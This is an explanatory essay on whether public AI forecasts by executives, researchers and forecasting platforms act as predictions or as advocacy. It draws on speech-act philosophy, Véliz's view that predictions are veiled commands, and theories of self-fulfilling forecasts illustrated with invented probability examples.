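# Public AI forecasts as prediction and as advocacy, and how to tell the two apart

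## What public AI forecasts are and why their purpose is disputed

A public AI forecast is a statement to a general audience about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, or how they will affect jobs, security or human survival. Researchers, company executives, forecasting websites, think tanks and campaigners all publish such forecasts. Many of them also want a particular outcome, such as a new law or more investment, so people disagree about whether the forecasts are meant to predict or to persuade.

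In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, made such a statement to the Financial Times about the work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months.

A reader who takes this as a prediction has to judge whether it is true, which means asking which tasks count, who would measure them, and whether it will have happened by August 2027. Believing it doesn't commit the reader to any particular action. If the reader takes it as advocacy, the question is whether to act on it. An employer might feel pressed to buy AI tools before competitors do, and an investor might feel pressed to back the company that makes them. Other remarks in the interview give some support to this second reading. *Microsoft AI chief gives it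 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Suleyman described his core mission as achieving "superintelligence" and argued that Microsoft must develop its own models at the frontier. But he could have that mission and still believe what he said about office work.

His later remarks also fit both readings. In June he said that he expected AI to help office workers complete tasks rather than replace their roles, as Mousicos reported in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (2026). His February sentence had also said "tasks", although the headline of Angelo's article changed this to "all white-collar work". A month before the June remarks, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off". Mousicos reports the retreat alongside mixed evidence on what AI has done for businesses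 so far. In *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* (2026), Dellinger describes a change of message from warning to "what feels like pacification". Either a forecaster who had learned from the evidence or an executive who wanted to calm the public would talk as Altman did.

### The forms a forecast takes

Researchers who run an expert survey put the same questions to many specialists and report the spread of their answers as a picture of opinion in the field. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review these methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it). In the large 2023 survey they rely on, the median respondent gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a similar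 survey a year earlier, the median was 2060. When the 2023 question was about the full automation of labour, the median answer was 2116, so the wording of a question can matter more than what respondents know about AI.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine probabilities from many volunteers into a running estimate on a precisely worded question. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at human level) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The platform must name something that a judge can verify, which is usually narrower and easier to achieve than what people mean by AGI. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

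Forecasters who use trend models project a measured quantity into the future. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. At that pace, going from five-hour tasks to forty-hour tasks takes three doublings, or 21 months; if each doubling takes four months, it takes 12. A trend model produces a date based on assumptions that readers can inspect and change, but it cannot show that the trend will continue or that completing long test tasks translates into useful office work.

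A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, such as *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail yields specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. A detailed story can be unlikely even if each part of it is likely. If a story has ten independent events and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

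Executives' essays are looser. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of roughly 14,000 words. *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a New York Times column carried by The Star, describes it as a manifesto. Such essays give an insider's view of where the technology is heading, usually with reasons to welcome or fear that outcome.

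A company target is an executive's statement of what the company intends to build, sometimes with a date. Suleyman's superintelligence is an example. The company is stating its intention and implying that it can succeed, so a missed target may reflect a change of plan as easily as a mistaken belief.

A policy plan recommends actions to governments or firms. One example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, also from the AI Futures Project, which promises a better outcome if people follow the plan. A plan can be sound even if nobody follows it.

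### Reading the numbers

Forecasters who are unsure when something will happen can spread their belief over several dates. The result is a probability distribution. Here is an invented one for the arrival of some AI capability:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 25% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 82% |
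| Later or never | 18% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median is 2030, the year in which the running total of probability passes 50%. A journalist could report either year and quote the forecaster correctly. The two differ because the distribution has a long tail on the late side, as forecasts of AI progress often do. The AI Futures Project, answering a reader's question, said that one reason for the tail is that growth in computing power and human labour slows in later years, which spreads the uncertainty over more years.

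A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. In the New York Times column, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, expects a superhuman AI coder in early 2027 "if current trends hold". If the trends break, the forecast has not been tested, so it has not failed. Readers tend to drop the condition, which can change the probability a great deal. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance if no government slows development, and gives that condition a 50% chance of being met. The overall chance of the event is at least 30% (half of 60%) but could be as high as 80%, depending on how likely the forecaster thinks the event is if a government does slow development, which the conditional forecast does not state.

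Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Someone who gives 70% to each of twenty events is well calibrated at that level if about fourteen of them happen. Measuring calibration takes many resolved forecasts, and the arrival of AGI will supply only one. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus community has a strong calibration record on resolved questions, but add that success on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. AI researchers have no track record on the arrival of AGI, however much they know about AI systems.

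A scoring rule grades a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is a common one: take the stated probability *p*, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Lower is better. For a forecaster who privately believes that the chance is *q*, the expected penalty for announcing *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. With a private belief of 70%, announcing 70% costs 0.21 on average and announcing 90% costs 0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper, since honest reporting earns the best expected grade. The protection lasts only while the grade is what the forecaster cares about. Sarma and colleagues warn that participants with stakes in AI companies may have reasons to distort prices on prediction markets, where trading takes the place of a scoring rule. And nobody applies a scoring rule to a newspaper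 interview.

Forecasts from 2026 differ widely. Amodei said at Davos in January that models could perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the team's dates slightly earlier again. The term refers to the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to replace about 5% of what people do over ten years.

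Readers cannot settle the dispute by checking which forecasts were right, because most of the dates have not arrived and the forecasts concern different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, its use in ordinary products and workflows, and its measurable effect on society. One person can expect AGI by 2030 and another no major effect on labour until 2045, and they may both be correct. Suleyman's "fully automated" could refer to any of these stages. The Irish Times quotes Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, as writing that predictions of AI catastrophe "are all over the place because we are clueless". Her explanation is too general, since differing definitions account for part of the spread, but it has some basis because Sarma and colleagues find substantial disagreement even among people who share definitions and information.

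### Prediction and advocacy are not opposites

Since readers cannot check the forecast soon, they turn to the author's purpose. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, that events can show to be right or wrong. Advocacy is communication meant to move an audience towards a choice the author favours. Because prediction is defined by what a text claims and advocacy by its purpose, a text can be either, both or neither. Arguments about purpose often go wrong by treating the two as mutually exclusive.

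The AI Futures Project's first-quarter update is prediction without advocacy. It defines an event, gives a median date and reports that the date has moved. It recommends no action, although the same team recommends policies elsewhere.

Advocacy without prediction is just as easy to find. In September 2026 Altman and Elon Musk backed calls to "slow the pace" of AI development. Such a call may be wise or foolish, but no later event could make it true or false. Some sentences in the future tense are also advocacy without prediction. In a sales brochure, "AI will transform your business" is meant to sell, and because it has no date or measure, no event could contradict it.

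In October 2026, Suleyman posted a summary of Acemoglu's views that contained both a forecast and a request. Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* (2026) quotes the forecast, that people should not expect "much more than about 5%" of what humans do to be replaced, and the request, to "stop building AI to replace people" and build it to make them better at their jobs. The two need different support. According to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu estimates that AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of work in the US economy. Based on how electricity and computers spread, he expects firms to automate a quarter of that within ten years, which gives the 5% figure. He calls it a rough estimate, and data on employment and productivity could show it to be wrong. The request rests on a view about which kind of AI is worth having, and someone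 who expects 30% could endorse it with more urgency than Acemoglu does.

An exercise script is neither a prediction nor advocacy, because organisers can use it without claiming that the imagined crisis will occur or favouring any response to it. In 2024, organisers of wargames about AGI gave participants such a crisis and asked what the government should do. Sarma and colleagues report that the recommendations varied dramatically with how participants defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

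The distinction between prediction and advocacy works better for passages than for whole documents. An executive's essay may make a forecast with a date on one page and a plea for regulation on the next, and a single label for the essay would obscure that it does both.

A public forecast can be both prediction and advocacy, which leaves three separate questions: what the author believes, what the author wants, and whether what they want has distorted what they say they believe. Suleyman, for example, may want companies to adopt AI quickly and also believe, on good grounds, that it will soon do most office tasks, while an author with nothing to gain may be badly wrong.

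Véliz calls predictions "wishful", meaning that what people desire influences what they expect, and she suspects that for some forecasters the dire numbers are at least partly a marketing strategy. In the notation of the scoring rule, wishful thinking can distort *q*, the private belief, while a marketing strategy makes *p*, the published figure, differ from *q*. A sincere but wishful forecaster reports *q* faithfully but still misleads the audience. Scoring enough resolved forecasts would expose bad figures of either kind, but it would not show which fault produced them. Forecasters often publish no *p* to score. Suleyman, for example, prefaced his remarks with "I think" and attached no probability to the 18 months.

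## Whether a prediction is a description, a warning, a promise or a command

Suleyman's remark about office work may have been an opinion, an attempt to hurry employers along, or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the problem with the sentence "You'll be more punctual in the future". A friend could say this as a prediction, and a manager could say it as a command or even a threat. The content is the same each time, but the force differs. Philosophers use "force" to mean how the speaker intends the hearer to take the content.

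### Saying, doing and bringing about

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the basic terms for studying force in lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. He distinguished three acts that a speaker can perform with one utterance. The locutionary act is saying words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as asserting, warning, promising or ordering. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as convincing or frightening someone. Suleyman's locutionary act was saying his sentence about office tasks, and his illocutionary act was at least a prediction. If an employer read the interview and bought AI tools the next day, the purchase was a perlocutionary effect, whether or not Suleyman wanted it.

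There is a rough test for telling the last two apart. A person can urge someone to shut the door by saying "I urge you to shut the door", but can't persuade them by saying "I persuade you to shut the door". Similarly, an executive can predict a shortage of chips by saying "I predict a shortage", but can't alarm investors by saying "I alarm you", because whether they are alarmed depends on them.

Austin also described how speech acts go wrong. If a passer-by with no authority "names" a ship, the act misfires and the ship isn't renamed. An order from someone without the authority to give it also misfires. If someone promises to come to lunch without intending to come, the promise is real but insincere, which Austin called an abuse. A forecast that its author does not believe is still a forecast, but it is an abuse in the same sense.

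John Searle, an American philosopher who developed Austin's work, sorted illocutionary acts into five classes, three of which matter for forecasts. In an assertion, the speaker presents something as true and expresses a belief. In a directive, such as an order, a request or advice, the speaker tries to get the hearer to do something and expresses a wish. In a commitment, such as a promise, the speaker undertakes to do something and expresses an intention. Under this scheme, a prediction is an assertion about the future.

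The three classes differ in what has to change when the words and the world do not match. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists say "coffee" but the basket holds tea. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that the detective corrects this by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Assertions should fit the world, whereas directives and commitments are attempts to make the world fit the words. A forecaster is like a detective who writes his list before the shopping trip. He has less to go on than a detective who can see the basket, but if the man buys tea, the forecaster's list was still wrong.

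Grammar does not show whether a speaker is predicting something or stating an intention, but asking why can. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, uses Anscombe's example of a student who says "I am going to fail this exam". Asked why, the student might give evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the class, in which case he was predicting. He might instead give a reason for wanting to fail, such as annoying his parents, in which case he was stating an intention. An executive who says "we will build superintelligence" can be asked the same question. An answer about trends in computing power supports a prediction, and an answer about the diseases superintelligence would cure supports an intention.

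A promise adds an obligation to the intention. People can promise only what they control, and they can't back out unless the other person releases them, whereas a forecaster who changes their mind can publish a new date.

### Véliz's argument

Anscombe began her book by defining "prediction" so broadly that it included orders. An order, as Hubbs (2016), in *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands*, quotes her, is "a description of a future action, addressed to the prospective agent", in a form whose point is to make that person do it. Carissa Véliz, the Oxford philosopher who called AI predictions "wishful", comes close to reversing this: she thinks that many predictions are orders. She argues for it in her book *Prophecy*, published in April 2026, and in the interviews that followed. The fullest of these is a Lawfare podcast, McBrien, Véliz and Patja's *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa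 Véliz* (2026). Her argument has five premises:

1. There are no facts about the future. Facts, "by their very nature, belong to the past", so a prediction is at best an educated guess, although it sounds like a description.
2. Some sentences act in the world instead of describing it. Her examples, which she traces to Austin, are an official marrying a couple and a parent telling a child to clean a room.
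3. A claim about the future implicitly tells people what to do. "It's going to rain tomorrow" means "Take your umbrella".
4. Predictions about people affect those people, whereas predictions about things do not affect the things. A student who hears "you're gonna fail" may do worse, but a forecast of rain does not make it rain.
5. People who make public predictions often have a financial or other interest in the future they describe, and enough standing to influence it. Her main example is technology executives.

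She concludes that many predictions, "even though they sound like descriptions, are actually veiled commands". She was more cautious in an interview with Nigel Warburton, *The best books on Prophecy*, where she said that predictions are "closer to" veiled commands and can also be warnings, estimates, desires or power plays. In *Predictions are Commands*, the podcast host Reid Blackman (2026) summarises the bolder thesis that leaders who say "AI adoption is inevitable" are giving a command and not making a prediction at all.

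Véliz may be right that a statement about tomorrow cannot be true today, a question philosophers have argued about since Aristotle. That would make a prediction uncertain, but it wouldn't make it a command. "This candidate will win the election" can be checked on election night, while "vote for this candidate" can never be checked. Véliz herself calls a prediction a hypothesis that people later confirm or deny. Elsewhere in the Lawfare interview she says that predictions are not falsifiable, but she is discussing people who lose an opportunity because of one. Someone refused bail because an algorithm predicted a crime never gets the chance to prove it wrong. That is a serious objection to acting on predictions, but it doesn't apply to a public forecast with a date and a measure.

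Her use of Austin relies on a distinction he later gave up. He first separated sentences that describe from sentences used to perform an act, then noticed that stating something is also an act. "I state that the room is dirty" works the same way as "I promise to clean it". Every description is therefore a speech act, so calling predictions speech acts doesn't show that they aren't descriptions.

The umbrella example shows that forecasts guide action, which nobody disputes. When rain is forecast, a commuter takes an umbrella and a farmer brings in the hay, but the forecaster ordered neither. Each combined the forecast with their own aims. Statements about the present also guide action, as when drivers hear that a bridge is closed and take another route. If guiding action made a statement a command, nearly every useful statement would be one. The example also fits poorly with Véliz's contrast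 between people and things, because the prediction she translates into a command is about the weather.

Véliz's examples involving people are of influence, which is perlocutionary in Austin's terms. A teacher who tells a student "you're gonna do great" may well improve the student's results without ordering anything. How a forecast can bring about its own fulfilment is a question about its effects, whether it is a description, a warning, a promise or a command. *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz's summary of her book, describes a press conference before the 1971 boxing match between Muhammad Ali and Joe Frazier, at which Ali predicted that it would be "no contest". She says that Ali was trying to intimidate Frazier, and that this spurred Frazier to fight harder and win. Ali's prediction was false and his attempt at intimidation backfired, but Frazier did not disobey him,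 because Ali had not given an order.

A forecaster's interest in an outcome does not give them the authority to order it. In their 1985 analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, Searle and Daniel Vanderveken distinguish a command from a request partly by the speaker's position, because only someone in authority can command. Suleyman has that authority over his own staff at Microsoft, but not over an accountant at another firm.

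The most direct objection to the thesis is that predictions can be false and commands cannot. Hubbs retells Anscombe's story of a doctor who orders a soldier to clench his teeth. The soldier takes out his false teeth, hands them over and tells the doctor to clench them. An onlooker who knew about the teeth could have predicted that the soldier would not obey, but this would not have contradicted the doctor. To contradict an order, someone has to refuse it or give the opposite order. An economist who answers "AI will replace most lawyers" with figures on lawyer hiring does contradict the speaker. If the sentence were only a command, the figures would be irrelevant and the fitting reply would be "no, we won't let it".

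### Where the thesis holds

Véliz has a good reply to this objection, which is that some sentences can be false and still be used to make a demand. "You are standing on my foot" is false if nobody is, but a person who says it on a crowded train is normally also telling someone to move. Searle called this an indirect speech act. So the objection refutes only the bold thesis that Blackman summarises. A prediction may also be a command, and the word "veiled" suggests that Véliz means this.

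According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hint counts as a further act only if the speaker intends the hearer to recognise that act and the hearer can work this out, usually because the intention best explains the remark. Someone who asks a smoker "do you intend to quit?" may hope that the smoker will quit, but the question does not have to be a suggestion, because curiosity could also explain it.

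When a chief executive tells staff that "AI adoption is inevitable", the executive probably wants them to stop objecting and start using the tools. The remark has little value as a forecast, since it has no date and no measure of adoption, and the staff know that the speaker sets budgets and decides promotions. The executive's response to dissent would help to confirm that it is a command. An employee who doubts a forecast is at worst mistaken, so if the executive reproaches the employee for being uncooperative, the remark was an instruction.

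Unlike a plain instruction, the word "inevitable" also presents the executive's decision, which employees could question, as a fact about the world for which nobody is responsible. Véliz makes a similar complaint about officials and companies that avoid responsibility for a decision by attributing it to an algorithm.

The case for calling the forecast a command is weaker when the same executive says the same words to newspaper readers. A company that supplies most of a market has some power over those readers because it can withdraw the version of its product that works without AI, so they may reasonably hear a threat. Most speakers have no such power and are at most urging or recommending, which Searle classes as directives but which are not commands.

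If a speaker veils a command so well that the hearer cannot recognise the intention, the speaker is trying to manipulate the hearer rather than performing an indirect speech act. Some of what Véliz calls power plays in disguise is manipulation of this kind. It can be worse than an order, because an employee can refuse an order, while a reader who comes to believe that resistance is hopeless sees nothing to refuse. On the unSILOed Podcast's *Prophecy and Prediction*, Véliz spoke of people "obeying predictions by believing them uncritically" and suggested that they treat predictions as "invitations for defiance". Defiance suits an instruction that deserves to be refused, but a suspect forecast calls for checking the evidence first, because it may be accurate.

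### Warnings and Hubinger's estimate

Warnings do not fit into any one of Searle's classes. A person can warn skaters that the ice is thin, which is an assertion, or warn them to keep off, which is a directive. Usually one sentence does both. Someone who gives a warning also hopes that the harm will not happen and so, unlike most forecasters, would be glad to be wrong.

Suppose someone shouts "You'll fall through!" at skaters on ice, and they turn back before anyone does. The shout was false as a flat prediction but succeeded as a warning. A more sensible reading is "You'll fall through if you go on", which asserts that the danger was real. That can be true even though no harm followed, or false if, say, the ice was half a metre thick. The skaters are safe either way, so the outcome can't show whether the warning was sound, and someone has to measure the ice to find out.

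On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly backed him. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his reply: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that the figure was his personal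 view, not the company's, and that he later said the risk from present models was low.

All of these sentences are assertions. In the first, Hubinger confirmed that the belief Coxon had described was sincere. He then gave a probability and reported on the state of research, without asking anyone to do anything. Even so, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that people outside the laboratories increasingly hear such figures "as a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment". The article compares them to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger would take that as advice to get off. Hubinger must have expected some alarm, and he was certainly asserting a danger. It is less clear that he was urging a particular response, because his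 wish to support a colleague explains the post about equally well. The radio station Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a British politician, responded by citing Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a new international treaty on AI. That recommendation was Jones's, although it was an effect of Hubinger's post.

The figure is also hard to prove wrong. Someone who puts extinction at 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely, so Hubinger can hope for survival without hoping that his estimate was mistaken. If humanity is still here in September 2036, that will be only weak evidence against his estimate. If we take his figure as exactly 10% and a sceptic puts the chance at 0.1%, survival has a probability of 0.9 on Hubinger's view and 0.999 on the sceptic's. Ten years of survival would therefore favour the sceptic by a factor of only 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11. Extinction would favour Hubinger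 by a factor of 100, but nobody would be left to record it. A reader who wants to judge the estimate has to ask how likely superintelligence is within the decade and whether anyone knows how to control it. Hubinger's remark that there is no plan bears on this, and researchers can check it now.

If Hubinger had privately put the chance at 1%, his post would have been insincere. The warning would fail if the people able to reduce the danger ignored it or thought it was about present models. An unconditional estimate has to account for the chance that people will heed warnings, so if governments and companies reacted far more strongly than Hubinger expected, his 10% forecast would have been too high even though the warning worked.

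Many critics of Hubinger's post objected to its effects or its aim rather than to its claim about the danger. Axios reports that people widely cast it as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The danger could be real in either case. According to NDTV Profit (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the education company Coursera, told a conference in New Delhi that businesses had strong incentives to hype fears about AI, and also that it was "ridiculous" to claim the technology could wipe out humanity. Only the second statement contradicts Hubinger. Ng supported it by comparing AI to aviation, where engineers made aeroplanes safer by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. The comparison works for failures that people survive and can study, but not for the kind Hubinger described, which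 would leave no one to make the repair.

### One sentence from four speakers

Suppose four people say "AI will write nearly all code within a year": an independent forecaster in a published forecast, a software vendor to a customer, the head of an AI laboratory to the programming staff, and a campaigner for programmers' jobs at a rally. Suppose also that they all mean that twelve months from now AI systems will produce at least 95% of the new code that professional programmers put into use. If the share turns out to be 60%, all four have said something false. But each has also done something different by saying it, and that can go wrong whether or not the prediction is true.

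| Speaker | Error | Insincerity | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent forecaster | The share falls short of 95% | She privately expects 60% | Readers come away no better informed, perhaps because she never defined "nearly all" |
| Vendor to a customer | The share falls short, or the product can't do this customer's work | He doubts the forecast or the product | The customer doesn't buy |
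| Laboratory head to staff | The share falls short; the instruction to use AI may be unwise but cannot be false | He doesn't believe the forecast, or doesn't want the staff to act on it | The staff go on writing code by hand |
| Campaigner at a rally | There was no real danger of reaching 95%, or reaching it would not have harmed programmers | She thinks the date absurd and uses it to frighten people | Nobody with the power to protect programmers does anything |

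The vendor has strictly spoken only about AI in general, but he may also have asserted something about his own product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies a test for this to an advertiser who says that Miracle Cream reversed hair loss in Bob, Mike and Fred. The advertiser has asserted that the cream will work for the reader only if the reader could call him a liar for not believing it himself. By the same test, a customer who asked "will it write our code?" and got the forecast as an answer could fairly call the vendor a liar if he didn't believe his product would do it. A customer who overheard the forecast in a speech probably could not. If the vendor answered "yes, I guarantee it", he would have made a promise, and the customer could complain that he broke it if the product fell short.

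If the models write only 60% of the laboratory's code, there are two possible explanations. The models may have been able to write 95%, but the staff ignored the laboratory head. In that case his instruction was clear and the staff failed to follow it, like the shopper who comes home with tea. Hubbs quotes the phrase that Anscombe took from the Greek philosopher Theophrastus for this kind of mistake, one "of performance, not of judgment". The head was still wrong as a forecaster, because he misjudged how his staff would behave. Alternatively, the models may not have been good enough, and the staff were like the soldier with no teeth to clench. It would then be unfair to blame them for disobedience, because the head was wrong about the models.

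If the campaigner's rally leads to a law that limits automated coding and keeps the share at 60%, her flat prediction was false but her warning succeeded. To defend the warning, she would need evidence that the share was heading for 95% without the law. If a vendor privately expected 60% but the share reached 97%, the vendor's public forecast would have been true even though it was meant to deceive.

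A forecast can be both prediction and advocacy in the sense that the speaker performs two illocutionary acts with one utterance, each with its own standard. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Assertion and Command*, objects to counting acts in this way. If someone mentions that the door is open and asks the hearer to close it, he says, the assertion and the command are "aspects of the same speech act". But even on his account, the speaker is wrong if the door is already shut, and the hearer has refused if it stays open. The same two standards apply to the laboratory head's sentence. Counting the code a year later would settle whether the forecast was right, but not whether the staff should have followed the instruction. They might reach 95% and find that nobody could maintain the software, or fall well short and still have been right to try.

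## How a published forecast can change what it forecasts

A forecast can change what it forecasts when people believe it and act differently as a result. If the head of a laboratory tells his programmers that AI will write nearly all code, he may raise the share of code that AI writes. A campaigner who says the same at a rally may lower it. To predict accurately what their listeners will do, forecasters therefore have to account for the effect of the forecast itself.

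### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, explained this with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money, and others see the queue and join it out of fear. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails, although it would have survived if nobody had believed the rumour. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". He thought this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

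The philosopher Karl Popper called the general phenomenon the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek myth in which Oedipus flees a prophecy that he will kill his father and, because he flees, meets and kills him. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, quotes Popper's definition of the effect as "the influence of the prediction on the predicted event". This includes predictions that help cause the event and predictions that help prevent it. Merton mentioned the second kind only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy", which most writers now call self-defeating. For example, a radio station's prediction of a traffic jam can prevent the jam if enough drivers take another road.

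Merton's word "false" is hard to apply to forecasts, because there may not yet be any fact for a forecast about 2030 to get wrong. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" violent beforehand, so Biggs asks what would have happened if the police had believed something else. If they would have held back and the crowd would have gone home, their belief produced the violence. He also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is the reason, so he does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

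A forecast can help cause an event that would have happened anyway. Suppose an analyst predicts that most large law firms will use AI to review contracts by 2028, and they do. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) would call the prediction transformative if the firms bought the software because of it and would not have bought it otherwise. It would call the prediction "operative" if they bought the software because of it but would soon have bought it anyway, just as a careless bonfire can cause a forest fire that lightning would have started an hour later. The paper counts both kinds as self-fulfilling. Anyone who wants to credit or blame the analyst needs to know which kind it was, but that depends on what the firms would have done without the prediction, which nobody observed.

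A forecast can also move behaviour towards what it predicts and still turn out false. Lowe discusses experiments from 1981 in which people could keep money or contribute it to a common pot. A strong version of economic theory predicted that nobody would contribute anything. Most groups gave between 40% and 60% of their money, but graduate students in economics gave about 20%. If studying the theory had made them less generous, the theory would have changed behaviour without coming true. Later studies have reached different conclusions about whether it did, because selfish people may also be more likely to study economics. Similarly, the forecast "AI will write all code next year" might have a large effect, such as raising the share of code written by AI from 40% to 60%, and still be false.

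### Accurate forecasts for an audience that reacts

Two papers showed in 1954 that a forecast can be accurate even when its audience reacts to it, so the forecaster need not keep adjusting the number for each new reaction without end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a market in which suppliers respond to a published price forecast, and Herbert Simon considered voters who respond to a published poll. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises their shared result: if the quantity has upper and lower limits and the public's reaction is continuous, at least one forecast comes true after its announcement.

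For a single probability, the proof is short. Let *p* be the announced probability and *R*(*p*) the true probability once people have heard it. The forecast is accurate if *R*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *R*. A probability can't be below 0 or above 1, so as *p* rises from 0 to 1, *R*(*p*) starts at or above *p* and ends at or below it. If *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never causes a jump in the reaction, the two must be equal for at least one value of *p*. Both papers used a more general theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer, which extends the argument to many quantities at once.

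Three invented cases show what the result does and doesn't give a forecaster.

In the first case, the event is that most large law firms adopt a certain AI tool within two years, and firms are more likely to buy it if they expect rivals to. Let *R* = 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Setting *R* = *p* gives *p* = 0.4. In the second, the event is a crippling AI-assisted attack on a hospital network, and hospitals strengthen their defences when they hear that an attack is likely. Let *R* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, which again gives *p* = 0.4. In the third, two rival governments are each deciding whether to start a crash programme to build powerful AI, and each is much more likely to start if it expects the other to. Let *R* = 0.1 + 0.8(3*p*² − 2*p*³). This curve is S-shaped and has three fixed points, at about 15%, 50% and 85%.

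| Announced probability | True probability: law firms | True probability: hospitals | True probability: governments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 27.5% | 52.5% | about 15% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | about 38% |
| 50% | 45% | 35% | 50% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.5% | about 85% |

In the first two cases the forecaster can find the answer, 40%, by trial and error. If the forecaster announces 10% for the law firms, the true probability is 25%. Announcing 25% raises it to 32.5%, and announcing 32.5% raises it to about 36%. Each revision halves the gap to 40%. For the hospitals, the forecasts land alternately below and above 40%, going from 10% to 55% to 32.5% to about 44%, but the gap also halves each time.

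A forecast of 40% is accurate in both cases, but the forecaster's influence differs. In the hospital case, announcing 80% lowers the true probability to 20%, half what it would be after the accurate forecast. An honest forecaster therefore leaves hospitals in more danger than one who exaggerates. The benefit of exaggerating may not last, since hospitals that notice it will react less to the next warning.

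With the two governments, revisions move the forecast away from 50%. A forecaster who starts at 45% finds that the true probability is about 44%, then about 43%, and ends up near 15%. One who starts at 55% ends up at 85%. The forecasts at 15% and 85% are stable because a small error shrinks with each revision, whereas a small error at 50% grows.

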